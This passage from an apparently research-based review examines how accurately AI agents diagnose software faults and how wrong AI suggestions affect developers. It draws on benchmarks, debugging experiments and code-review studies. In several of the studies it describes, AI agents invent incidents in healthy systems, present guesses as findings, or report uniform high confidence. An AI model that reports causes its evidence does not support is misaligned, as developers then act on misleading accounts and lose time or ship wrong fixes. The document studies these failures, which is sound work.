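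Riddell and colleagues found the same kind of anchoring in their smaller models. They had GPT-5 label 3,073 runs for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Runs with anchoring were at least 45% less likely to contain the right answer than runs without it. Hard faults could produce both the anchoring and the wrong answers, so this doesn't show that anchoring causes wrong answers. But an agent that anchors on a hypothesis also gives the developer one-sided evidence, because it stops looking for anything else.

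Lu and colleagues used their list of failures to build DiagGuard, which adds instructions and tools to an existing agent. Before its first query, the agent gets an overview of the available data and a reminder of the checks that agents tend to skip. It also has to reconcile its answer with the evidence it has collected before committing to it. DiagGuard improved accuracy at naming the faulty service by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark.

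Twelve of those combinations used the same 57 faults, so the smallest gain amounts to two faults. The agent with the largest gain had started at 3.5%. The evidence is firmer for a set of 400 incidents that the researchers ran five times each. Accuracy on these rose from 43.5% to 52.5%, which still left nearly half the answers wrong, and the cost per incident rose from 9 cents to 16. On the 57 faults, DiagGuard made agents skip fewer checks but did not significantly change how often they confused the calling service with the one it called.

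### Correct answers without the evidence

A correct diagnosis can also be a guess. For each fault, Wang and colleagues listed the facts an investigator would need to establish, allowing for different routes to the same conclusion. In 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases, GPT-5 gave the right answer without establishing them all. These cases made up a little under half of its correct answers.

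The researchers checked 100 such runs from three models by hand. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without looking for the setting or resource that caused it. In 22, the agent guessed when the evidence still allowed other causes. Only five had reached the answer by a sound route that the researchers hadn't listed. In one case outside this count, an agent saw that the slowest tenth of requests to the shop's product catalogue now took four seconds or more instead of about two milliseconds. It correctly reported an artificial delay in the code without ever opening the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds.

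A developer who gets that answer still has to open the file to confirm it, which takes longer than if the agent had quoted the line. A wrong guess could have come with an explanation that looked just as good. Lu and colleagues found that even in runs that named the right service, the agents' accounts of how the fault had spread were only partly right, scoring at most 0.67 out of 1 on the links between services.

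### An incident that did not exist

All of these benchmarks contain a fault to find. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, also asked agents about a working system. They work for Causely, which sells a tool that gives agents a map of a system's dependencies. They ran the study to test whether that tool helps, so they had an interest in agents doing badly without it.

The system was a demonstration shop with 24 services. In one test, the researchers falsely reported a high rate of errors at checkout and asked for the root cause. Codex, running GPT-5.4 mini, found refused connections in the checkout log and traced them to a restart of the product catalogue. The restart had happened 74 minutes earlier, and nothing was wrong any more. In another run, a different agent tried to test a connection with a program that wasn't available in its working directory. It took the failed test as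 a sign that checkout was down and described the effects on several other services.

Each agent answered three questions about the healthy system. Without Causely's tool, two of the four agents invented an incident in two of their three answers, and the other two never did. With the tool, one agent still invented an incident in one answer. These are far too few answers to estimate a false-alarm rate. In two of the three questions, the user also claimed that something was wrong, so the test partly measures willingness to contradict the user, though developers do ask leading questions like these. With no real cause to find, a developer could refute the restart story only by noticing the time of the restart or finding that checkout was working.

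AI models can also give unsupported diagnoses when the evidence is incomplete. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) describes a recording of a device joining a Wi-Fi network. The recording stopped after the second of four messages. A human expert called it inconclusive, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 concluded that the network had rejected the device because of a wrong password.

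### Whether stated confidence helps

In Henry and colleagues' tests on 87 Wi-Fi recordings, the model reported a confidence of exactly 0.95 in 71% of cases, regardless of how hard the case was. Reviewers can't use identical scores to choose which of those answers to check. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026), apparently using the same cases, reports that accuracy did not rise steadily with stated confidence.

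*ARGUS* (2026), a diagnosis tool for Kubernetes, originally had the model rate its own confidence. The rating changed between runs of the same scenario, so it was replaced with a fixed rule based on how many of the tool's queries succeeded and how many other sources the tool had found.

Signals from outside the model look more promising. In the Wi-Fi cases, a score based on whether repeated runs agreed and whether the cited evidence was valid rose with accuracy, although its designers set the weights by hand.

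### Whether better tools make subtler mistakes

A higher hit rate means fewer wrong hypotheses, but those that remain may be harder to spot. Improvements probably remove crude errors first, because the available evidence plainly contradicts them. The remaining errors would then be on faults where the evidence is misleading, and the reviewer has to judge the hypotheses from that same evidence.

None of these studies timed people as they refuted the errors of a weaker and a stronger tool, which would directly test whether the stronger tool's errors are harder to catch. The nearest data are on the kinds of error. When Lu and colleagues switched their agent from Qwen3.5-Plus to Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrong answers fell from 104 to 50 out of 500. Qwen skipped a needed check on a specific resource in 63.5% of its failures, against 34% for Sonnet. Sonnet more often misread what it found, mixing up the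 two ends of a call in 86% of its failures, against 61.5% for Qwen. A reviewer can notice a missing check by reading the list of queries, but to catch a misreading they have to interpret the data themselves. The stronger model's errors were therefore probably harder to spot on average, although it still mixed up the two ends of a call in fewer cases (about 43, against 64 for Qwen).

Cloud-OpsBench provides a second comparison. Its published accuracies can be used to estimate the share of wrong answers that name the right component, but only roughly because of rounding.

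| Model in Cloud-OpsBench | OnlineBoutique: correct | Wrong answers naming the right component | TrainTicket: correct | Wrong answers naming the right component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 22% | 26% | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 38% | 26% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 41% | 42% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 47% | 62% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 56% | 68% | 6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 45% | 53% | 26% |

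On OnlineBoutique, the better models' wrong diagnoses more often name the right component. GPT-5 was right more than three times as often as Qwen3-8B, but it named the right component and the wrong cause about as often (18 per 100 faults, against 17), so these answers made up a larger share of its errors. On TrainTicket, the trend is mostly reversed. The hardest faults there are slow networks and overloaded machines that leave every service looking healthy, and GPT-5 diagnosed none of them correctly.

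There is some evidence that better tools make subtler mistakes, but this isn't a general rule and seems to depend on which faults the tool still can't diagnose. A diagnosis that names the wrong component also isn't necessarily easy to refute, as the shared database example shows.

### What the benchmarks leave out

These studies provide the hit rate for the break-even formula but not the confirmation or refutation times, because none of them measured how long a person takes to check an answer.

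Benchmarks also favour faults that leave good evidence. Wang and colleagues discarded 46 of 800 candidate faults because they didn't produce stable or diagnosable symptoms, and kept only cases where the agents' tools could reach every fact needed for the diagnosis. The nightly import would have been a poor candidate because its most useful evidence is gone by morning. Real teams also know things nobody has written down, such as a supplier's change to its export software last month.

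Using real incidents would help with some of this, but the right answer would be less certain. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports from five cloud services, including GitHub and Google Cloud. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to state the cause from a short description of each incident. The official cause is sometimes vague. For example, the official cause of one Gmail delay is that a configuration change affected how Gmail manages traffic. The researchers scored answers by their resemblance to the official text, and every model averaged between about 77 and 82 out of 100 on their measure of similarity in meaning. They warn that an answer can score well and still name the wrong cause, so these scores don't show how often the models were right.

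The hit rate also depends on the mix of faults, which researchers choose for a benchmark and developers for their own work. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 diagnosed about 88% of the easy and medium faults and none of the hard ones. At those rates, a team that gave it three easier faults for every hard one would get a correct diagnosis about 66% of the time. With three hard faults for every easier one, that would fall to 22%, well below the 37% needed to break even in the earlier one-hour example. Developers who ask an AI only after an hour of searching on their own probably have a mix closer to the second.

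## Experiments in which people debug with right and wrong suggestions

Benchmarks measure how often a tool is right, but not how a wrong answer affects the person who receives it. To study that effect, researchers have watched people debug with suggestions that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. Most of these experiments used hypotheses written by people or patches from automatic repair tools, rather than chatbot output. A patch implies a hypothesis because it changes the code that supposedly causes the fault. A few smaller experiments let people question a chatbot freely.

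### A wrong hypothesis next to a right one

In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza had 20 people from a graduate software engineering course debug three web programs of 36 to 45 lines, taken from Stack Overflow questions. Participants had a median of two years' experience in industry. For the first seven minutes of each task, they could run the program but not see its code. For the next ten minutes, they could read the code and documentation but not run anything. For the last 20 minutes, they could do both and edit the code. They wrote down their hypotheses at every stage.

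When the code first appeared, participants got no help, two suspicious places in the code, or two hypotheses about the bug, depending on the task. The researchers wrote the hypotheses themselves, to imitate a good but imperfect tool. The first was always wrong and the second right, and each came with a way to test it. For a program that failed to make part of a web page visible, the wrong hypothesis was that it set the wrong style property, and the right one was that it misused a function that returns a collection of page elements. The wrong hypotheses came from Stack Overflow questions with similar symptoms but different causes, which made them somewhat plausible. But in a program of 37 lines, a developer can probably check the style property in under a minute.

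Participants fixed the fault in 16 of 20 sessions with the two hypotheses, 13 of 20 with the suspicious places and 11 of 20 with no help. The success rate with hypotheses (80%) was less than one and a half times the rate with no help (55%). The paper describes people with hypotheses as six times more likely to succeed, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which are successes divided by failures. The odds were 4 with hypotheses and about 1.2 with no help, a ratio of 3.3. Adjusting for the task and for each person's experience and knowledge raises the ratio to 6.2. On the raw counts alone, a difference of five sessions could be chance, so the result depends on the adjustment.

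The hypotheses did not significantly change how long debugging took. With them, the median time to a fix was shorter on two programs (24 minutes against 28, and 12 against 14.3) and longer on the third (18.1 against 13.5). In six of the 20 sessions that failed across all three conditions, the participant had written down the right cause by the second stage but still could not fix the bug.

When participants in this experiment received hypotheses, they always got a pair with one right answer. That made the pair a better source than their own guesses, of which 39% were right by the end of the unaided sessions. The same paper also describes a developer who had no guarantee of a right explanation. While streaming his work online, he spent about 20 minutes testing wrong explanations from Stack Overflow for a C++ error. Two viewers then suggested the right cause, and a three-word search led him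 to the fix.

### Five patches that all pass the tests

Having a right answer among the suggestions isn't always enough to help people debug. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) asked 12 doctoral students with programming experience to fix two faults in C programs. All of them knew which line was faulty. Six also got five patches for each fault, one correct and four wrong, all of which passed the existing tests. The researchers warned these six that a patch could pass the tests and still be wrong, but did not tell them that one was correct.

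The six participants with patches produced about as many correct fixes as the others and were no faster. In seven of their 12 submissions, they used a supplied patch unchanged, usually a wrong one. They spent about eight of the allowed 40 minutes looking at the patches. For one fault, the correct patch removed a whole condition from the code, and participants paid little attention to patches that made such a large change.

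Participants in the hypothesis experiment had two hypotheses and a test for each. In this experiment, the obvious test gave the same result for all five patches, and many of the patches differed by a single condition. To choose between them, participants had to understand the program well enough to think of an input on which the patches would behave differently. With 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it showed little sign of the large benefit that a correct patch might be expected to bring.

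### Only a wrong suggestion

Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, tested what happens when a developer gets one suggestion and it is wrong. Their 40 participants were graduate and senior undergraduate students with a median of six years' programming experience. Each worked on four real faults from open-source Java projects, for up to about half an hour per fault. For one fault they got no suggestion, and for another they got a wrong patch that passed all the project's tests. For the other two they got correct patches, one from a repair tool and one from the project's developers. The researchers did not tell participants which patches were correct, but did tell them that passing the tests does not prove a patch correct.

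| Suggestion in Eladawy and colleagues' experiment | Correct fix | Wrong fix that passes the tests | Fix that fails the tests | No fix | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 24.9 min |
| Wrong patch | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 | 23.5 min |
| Correct patch from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 19.6 min |
| Correct patch from the developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 16.6 min |

(The first two rows each cover 40 sessions. The last two cover 45 and 44, because for one fault the two correct patches were identical and the researchers counted those nine sessions twice.)

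With a wrong patch, correct fixes fell from 15 to eight. The paper reports this as a 65% fall, which is again a change in the odds, and the evidence for it is fairly weak (p = 0.08). The evidence is much stronger for the rise in wrong fixes that passed the tests, from six to 27. Participants rated the wrong patches below the correct ones, so they had some suspicion of them, but two-thirds still submitted a wrong fix that passed the tests. The researchers found no sign that more experienced participants were better at recognising wrong patches.

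The wrong patch did not measurably lengthen sessions, which were slightly shorter on average with it than without help, a difference well within chance. Judged by time alone, asking for a patch would never lose time in this experiment, however rarely the tool was right. That is because most people accepted the wrong patch, or something equivalent to it, instead of refuting it. Looking only at time therefore repeats the mistake described earlier of counting escaped errors as time saved. The time limit also makes the unaided average of 24.9 minutes too low, because 15 of the 40 unaided sessions ended without a fix.

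A rough break-even calculation can use these counts instead of minutes. If a tool's patches had the effects in the table, it would have to be right about 23% of the time for people to produce as many correct fixes as they do unaided, and about 78% of the time for them to produce no more wrong fixes that pass the tests than they do unaided. Between those two rates, the tool adds both correct fixes and wrong ones that pass the tests, mostly because people who would have given up now submit something. This assumes that all of the tool's wrong patches pass the tests. Patches that fail them would be much easier to reject.

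An older and larger experiment, Tao, Kim and colleagues' *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), found much the same. It recruited 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 people from an online marketplace for small jobs. For each of five real bugs, participants got a good patch, a poor patch or just the name of the buggy method. All the patches passed the tests, and they were labelled good or poor based on how developers and students had ranked them in a survey. With a good patch, 71% of submitted fixes were correct, compared with 48% with the method name and 33% with a poor patch. The average times, in the same order, were 14.7, 17.3 and 16.3 minutes, and did not differ significantly.

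The drop from 48% to 33% is again only marginally significant (p = 0.09), but two experiments with different faults, tools and people found effects in the same direction, and one of them included professional engineers. Good patches helped most on the hardest fault, where 70% of the fixes submitted by people who had one were correct, while nobody in the other two groups fixed it.

### Wrong suggestions that help

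A wrong suggestion can also be useful, in which case x in the break-even formula is negative. *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020) provides some direct evidence. Thirty students tried to fix four faults with no help, with a set of generated patches, or with the same patches and a tool for filtering them. For two of the faults, every patch in the set was wrong. Ten students tried each combination of fault and help, with 30 minutes for each attempt.

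One of these two faults had eight wrong patches, which contained partly correct code. Eight of ten students fixed it with the patches, compared with five of ten without, and those with the patches were faster. The other fault had 24 wrong patches full of meaningless code. Only five of ten students fixed it with the patches, compared with all ten without, and those with the patches were slower. With ten people in each group, the rise from five to eight could easily be chance, but the fall from ten to five is less likely to be. The two faults also differed in how many patches they had, so patch quality may not fully explain the results.

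Students who were given 48 patches for another fault, one of them correct, complained that there were too many to review, and fewer of them fixed the fault than students who worked without help.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), a much larger classroom study, also found that people can repair nearly correct programs quickly in some conditions. In the course, 917 beginners wrote prompts, which GPT-4o mini turned into short C programs. If a program passed the hidden tests, the platform usually replaced it with a version containing one small planted bug and showed the student that it failed. Students edited the code directly more often, and their next attempt succeeded more often, after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their prompt.

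The comparison favours the planted bugs, because in those cases the student had already described the task well enough to get a correct program. Unlike the connection pool hypothesis, every one of these near misses immediately failed a test. The students knew that the code was wrong and that most of it was probably right, whereas the developer who raises the pool limit sees the failures stop.

### A chatbot and a strict checker

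The patch experiments used tests that wrong fixes could pass. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, gave programmers a much stricter check. Their nine faulty programs were in Eiffel, a language in which programmers specify exactly what each routine must do. A tool called AutoProof tries, at the press of a button, to prove that the code does it. Everyone had two hours. One group could consult GPT-4o mini, and the other could use no AI.

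The researchers randomly assigned 29 volunteers to the groups, but four of the 14 in the AI group never turned up, which left 10 people with the chatbot and 15 without. The group without the chatbot solved more tasks, with a higher minimum, median and maximum, and submitted fewer incorrect solutions. The chatbot seemed to save some time on the easier tasks, but nobody who used it solved the hardest one. When people failed to solve a task, chatbot users tended to spend longer on it before they stopped. Chatbot users sent an average of 2.8 prompts for each task they solved and 3.6 for each one they did not.

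From the screen recordings, the researchers identified a pattern that they call the hallucination loop. It went roughly like this:

1. The chatbot proposes a plausible but wrong fix.
2. The programmer tries it, and the proof fails.
3. The programmer asks for a correction or makes a small change to the proposed code, without going back to what causes the fault.
4. The proof fails again, and the programmer still doesn't understand why.
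5. This continues until the programmer gives up or changes approach.

The loop appeared mostly on the two hardest tasks. In a related case, the chatbot listed several problems in one program, some of them imaginary, and proposed a fix for each. One of the fixes was right, but the participant tried them one at a time and gave up before reaching it.

People could check each fix at the press of a button and reject it quickly, but they lost a lot of time because they tried so many. AutoProof checks the code, not the diagnosis behind it, so a failed proof can mean either that the chatbot has the wrong cause or that it has the right cause and wrote the fix badly. In the second case, the programmer should try another small change. With the stopping rule from the earlier model, many of these people would probably have returned to their own search sooner.

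The harm from a wrong suggestion seems to depend on how people check the fix. Wrong suggestions mainly slowed down people who used AutoProof, because they could not mistake a bad fix for a good one. When people used ordinary tests, the main harm was incorrect code, because they submitted the bad fix and stopped.

### Experienced and inexperienced users

Less experienced programmers solved more of the Eiffel tasks with the chatbot than without it, while those with at least five years' experience solved fewer. This fits the break-even formula, since experienced programmers need less time unaided, so the chatbot must be right more often to save them time. People who knew Eiffel well may have been an exception, perhaps because they could spot bad advice quickly.

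Experienced programmers sent the chatbot 4.9 prompts on average and used its output 0.9 times, while inexperienced ones sent 25 and used its output ten times. When the researchers grouped participants by working style, those who used the chatbot's answers and the proof results in their own reasoning succeeded most often. Those who followed its suggestions one after another rarely succeeded and often gave up. Better programmers may simply work in the first way, so this doesn't show that others would do better by copying them.

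These comparisons all rest on a handful of people. The researchers ran no statistical tests because they thought the sample was too small, and the four missing volunteers could have changed the result. GPT-4o mini is also weak by 2026 standards and had probably seen little Eiffel code. A current model would probably fix most of these programs at the first attempt, and a current agent could run AutoProof itself and discard some bad fixes before anyone saw them. So the finding that the chatbot group did worse is a poor guide to today's tools. The loop will probably remain a problem for longer, because it arises whenever a tool can't solve a fault and keeps producing plausible answers, but it should affect fewer faults.

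### Why two hypotheses helped and a chatbot did not

Alaboudi and LaToza found that people did better with imperfect suggestions, but Huang, Mustafin and colleagues found that they did worse. Both results can be right, because the participants in the two experiments were in different situations after they rejected a wrong suggestion.

In the hypothesis experiment, participants who ruled out the style property had another explanation ready and a test for it, and that explanation was certain to be right, though they didn't know this. In the loop, the programmer rejects a piece of code and asks the same source for another idea. That source may never provide a right answer, and the programmer has no clear point at which to drop the underlying diagnosis. The five C patches were an intermediate case because a right answer was present but there was no easy test to identify it. People did neither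 better nor worse there.

This suggests that a debugging tool should offer at least two explanations and a test to tell them apart. For the nightly import, that would mean proposing both the small pool and the held lock, and telling the developer to check what the 20 connections are doing. But the experiments also differed in language, program size and the chance of getting a right answer, among other things. Nobody has yet varied only the presence of an alternative explanation, so its effect is plausible but untested.

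### Rejecting right suggestions

People can also lose time by ignoring good advice. *Who's the Leader?* (Bo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance, following the AI when it is wrong, from under-reliance, not following it when it is right. The researchers gave eight students with a little machine-learning experience a program that predicts who has a high income, with three problems planted in it. The students could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, as much as they liked during a one-hour session.

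Every student fixed or tried to fix at least one of the three problems, and two dealt with all three. The original program scored 0.16 on a standard measure of accuracy, and the best achievable score was about 0.32. The students' versions scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one student made the program worse.

Students who asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, and then followed the answer tended to over-rely on ChatGPT. Students who came with their own plan tended to under-rely on it, though most of the best scores came from this group. A plan could also be wrong. One student asked for code to standardise the data, which this type of model doesn't need, and ChatGPT supplied it without pointing this out. Broad questions sometimes produced more than ten suggestions, and some students missed good ones because they didn't have time to go through them all.

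Fixes for machine-learning faults are particularly hard to check, because a change moves a score up or down instead of making a test pass. One student spent a long time trying different model settings without success because the values ChatGPT suggested did not suit the data. Students who did better on a machine-learning quiz beforehand also ended with much better scores. The study had only eight participants and no group working without ChatGPT, so it can describe these mistakes but can't show how common or serious they are.

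### What remains untimed

None of these experiments separately measured how long people take to reject a wrong suggestion. The 23.5 minutes in Eladawy and colleagues' experiment is an average over people who rejected the wrong patch and found the real fault, people who accepted it, and people who gave up. The eight minutes that the C programmers spent looking at patches doesn't measure rejection time either, because most of them then chose a wrong patch.

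Newer experiments often use other measures. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), an experiment on AI explanations of programming errors, gives people three attempts at each repair and records the time only for those who succeed. This is a reasonable way to compare explanations, but it leaves out the time spent by anyone who failed all three attempts because a bad explanation misled them.

People often get stuck without AI too, so experiments need a comparison group. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, followed 43 software engineering students through a term-long project, and some described getting stuck because AI gave them wrong information. The paper also summarises earlier experiments. In one, ten advanced students spent three hours changing an unfamiliar program, half of them with ChatGPT. Nine got stuck at least once, including at least four of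 the five without ChatGPT. In another, 22 students did three short software tasks. Those with ChatGPT were no more productive than those with traditional resources, and they were significantly more frustrated.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) comes closest to timing people as they check a current agent's work. Its researchers wrote a multiple-choice question about each of ten records of real sessions with coding agents, on what the agent had done, where it had gone wrong or why. Participants answered faster and more accurately when they saw the records in a visual display the researchers had designed than when they saw them as the plain output of OpenCode, a coding agent that runs in a terminal.

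The time it takes to refute an agent's hypothesis therefore probably depends on both the hypothesis and how the agent presents its work. But unlike a developer reading an agent's diagnosis at work, these participants had a list of possible answers, and they knew from many of the questions that there was an error to find.

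## Experiments on whether reviewers notice plausible errors

In the debugging experiments, people knew there was a fault, and the researchers had often warned them that a suggestion might be wrong. Reviewers at work usually have less reason to be suspicious, because much of what a good AI tool produces is right and its mistakes look like the rest of its output. Psychologists began studying how well people notice errors in such conditions long before language models existed, starting in aviation.

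### Monitoring an automatic system

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine detected only some of these, and participants were supposed to notice the rest. The share it detected stayed high or low throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

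After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. The researchers took this as the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference.

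In a later review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency and automation bias both affect experts as well as novices. They also concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. They treat the two as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. If they are right, a software team can't expect much from telling reviewers to read AI output carefully.

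### When light checking makes sense

Attention given to the monitor is not available for steering. Someone who divides their time well between the two may still check a reliable system only now and then and miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove that they checked too little.

The same holds for code. Suppose that checking an AI's output takes ten minutes and catches half of the errors, and that each missed error wastes 240 minutes, as in the earlier model. Checking then saves time on average only if more than one output in 12 is wrong. A developer whose tool is wrong one time in 20 does better on average to skip the check, but an observer who counts only the missed errors will think the developer complacent.

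To distinguish complacency from a sensible division of attention, researchers would have to record how often people check and compare that with the best rate, given how common errors are, how much effort checking takes, and how much harm missed errors do. They could also change the conditions. People who divide their attention sensibly should check more when errors become more common or more harmful, and should become less confident when they learn that their checks have been failing, while complacent people would carry on much as before.

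The 1993 experiment gives some support to each side. People noticed the failures when they had nothing else to do, so they probably missed them in the full simulation because they were attending to other things, which may have been sensible. The effect of constant reliability is harder to explain this way. If people had simply matched their monitoring to the average error rate, the group with changing reliability should have done about as well as the high and low groups combined, but it did much better. However, it is also reasonable to look more often at a system whose reliability keeps changing. Detection scores can't settle this because they don't measure how often people looked.

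### A coding agent with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) studied this question with coding agents. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake, or once the AI had proved reliable on a task. One said that when they were really busy, they might not notice that they had stopped checking.

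The main experiment had 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, all of whom knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks, in two rounds of three, with an agent that wrote code directly into their file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. Before they could hand in a task, the code had to pass a set of automatic checks, which they were told in the instructions covered only basic functionality.

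In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, had a silent defect for another, and had a visible defect for the third. Code with a silent defect passed the checks, while a visible defect made them fail and display a comment explaining the problem. The order varied between participants.

Participants readily identified the visible defects, though the paper gives no percentage. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%); one of the 72 tasks had no usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect survived, the participant gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence that the solution met every requirement.

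After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. The silent defect had survived in 26 of 36 cases, so most participants had just learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. In the second round, it was 4.22 when they fixed the defect and 3.94 when they didn't. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't deserve more effort. But a sensible decision to save effort is hard to reconcile with these ratings, because participants who chose to check less could still have said they were unsure.

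This experiment tests how reviewers handle plausible errors, but not in a setting where most of the agent's output is correct. The agent's first version was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, and half of the code that initially passed the checks was defective. Reviewers of a more reliable agent would have less reason to look closely and might catch a smaller share of its errors, though higher stakes could have the opposite effect.

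### Why generic checks miss a silent defect

People who missed a silent defect relied on the required checks alone in only six of the 43 cases. In 23, they made only generic additional checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work. In five, they tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

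One task was to total a gym member's charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored both cancelled charges and refunds. The supplied example passes whether or not the code handles refunds properly, so running it again adds no information. A test with a cancelled charge also passes. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund exposes the defect, because the total should be zero and isn't. To think of that test, the participant has to ask what could be wrong with the refunds in particular.

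By definition, the available checks don't catch a silent defect, so a reviewer who repeats them spends time and learns almost nothing. One participant said about the supplied tests and the required check, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example for merging tags never mixed upper and lower case, so they tried a mixed-case example, and it failed.

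| Task in *Looks Fine to Me* | Silent defect | Input that reveals it | Fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates upper and lower case in the last step | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min |
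| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min |
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class starting as another ends | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min |

The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The defect that almost everyone missed is a comparison that uses "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

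### What helped people catch the defects

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so a team couldn't use confidence to decide whose reviews to double-check.

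Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They made extra checks in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. One participant said that failing a task they had felt sure of made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly. Few reviewers at work learn within an hour which of their approvals were wrong. Practice may also have helped.

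The effect of a visible failure may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This looks like complacency returning after a single success, but the second figure comes from only six people, and overall participants caught silent defects about as often before a visible failure as after one. The experiment was also too short to show whether reviewers become less careful over months, which would have to be studied using project records.

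### Rejecting takes longer than accepting

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring confirmation and refutation times. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true, here about a function's result, and raises an error if it isn't. In the study, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, each read ten short functions and judged whether the AI-written assertion that came with each one was correct.

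Reviewers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. For one function, which returns the elements that two lists share, 92% recognised that the correct assertion was correct, but only 10% recognised that the incorrect one was wrong. The incorrect assertion fails only if the first list contains a shared element more than once.

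| Programmers' judgement of an assertion | Average time |
|---|---|
| Accepted a correct one | 103 seconds |
| Rejected a correct one | 108 seconds |
| Rejected an incorrect one | 123 seconds |
| Accepted an incorrect one | 97 seconds |

Rejecting a wrong assertion took about 19% longer than accepting a right one, and accepting a wrong one was quickest. The task was much smaller than checking a diagnosis, since nobody had to reproduce a failure or find the right answer afterwards. The ratio of rejection time to acceptance time could be very different for a real bug.

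Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more people to think aloud. When these people judged an assertion wrong, they usually worked through an input on which it would fail, but in most of those cases they already suspected the assertion was wrong and were looking for confirmation. This may explain why people miss wrong assertions that look right, since they tend to look for a counterexample only after something seems off.

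Written explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people judged less accurately than with an exact explanation and felt more confident than with no explanation. Programming experience made no measurable difference, unlike in the agent experiment, where participants had to come up with a test and understand its output. Those tasks may depend more on skill than a yes-or-no judgement does.

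### AI comments in code review

A reviewer can also have an AI read the code first and leave comments. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 developers, all but one of whom were working professionals. The researchers planted 48 problems in six small programs, each written in both Java and Python. The problems ranged from duplicated code and misleading documentation to bugs, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

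The developers reviewed some programs without help, some starting from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4), and some starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this last kind of review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was automatic. Each condition had 24 reviews.

| Result in Tufano and colleagues' experiment | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
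|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Time per review (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers given ChatGPT's review reported more problems but no more of the planted ones, and the problems ChatGPT added were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of all the problems from 1 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the planted problems, 1.8 for the others that people found without help, and 1.6 for ChatGPT's additions.

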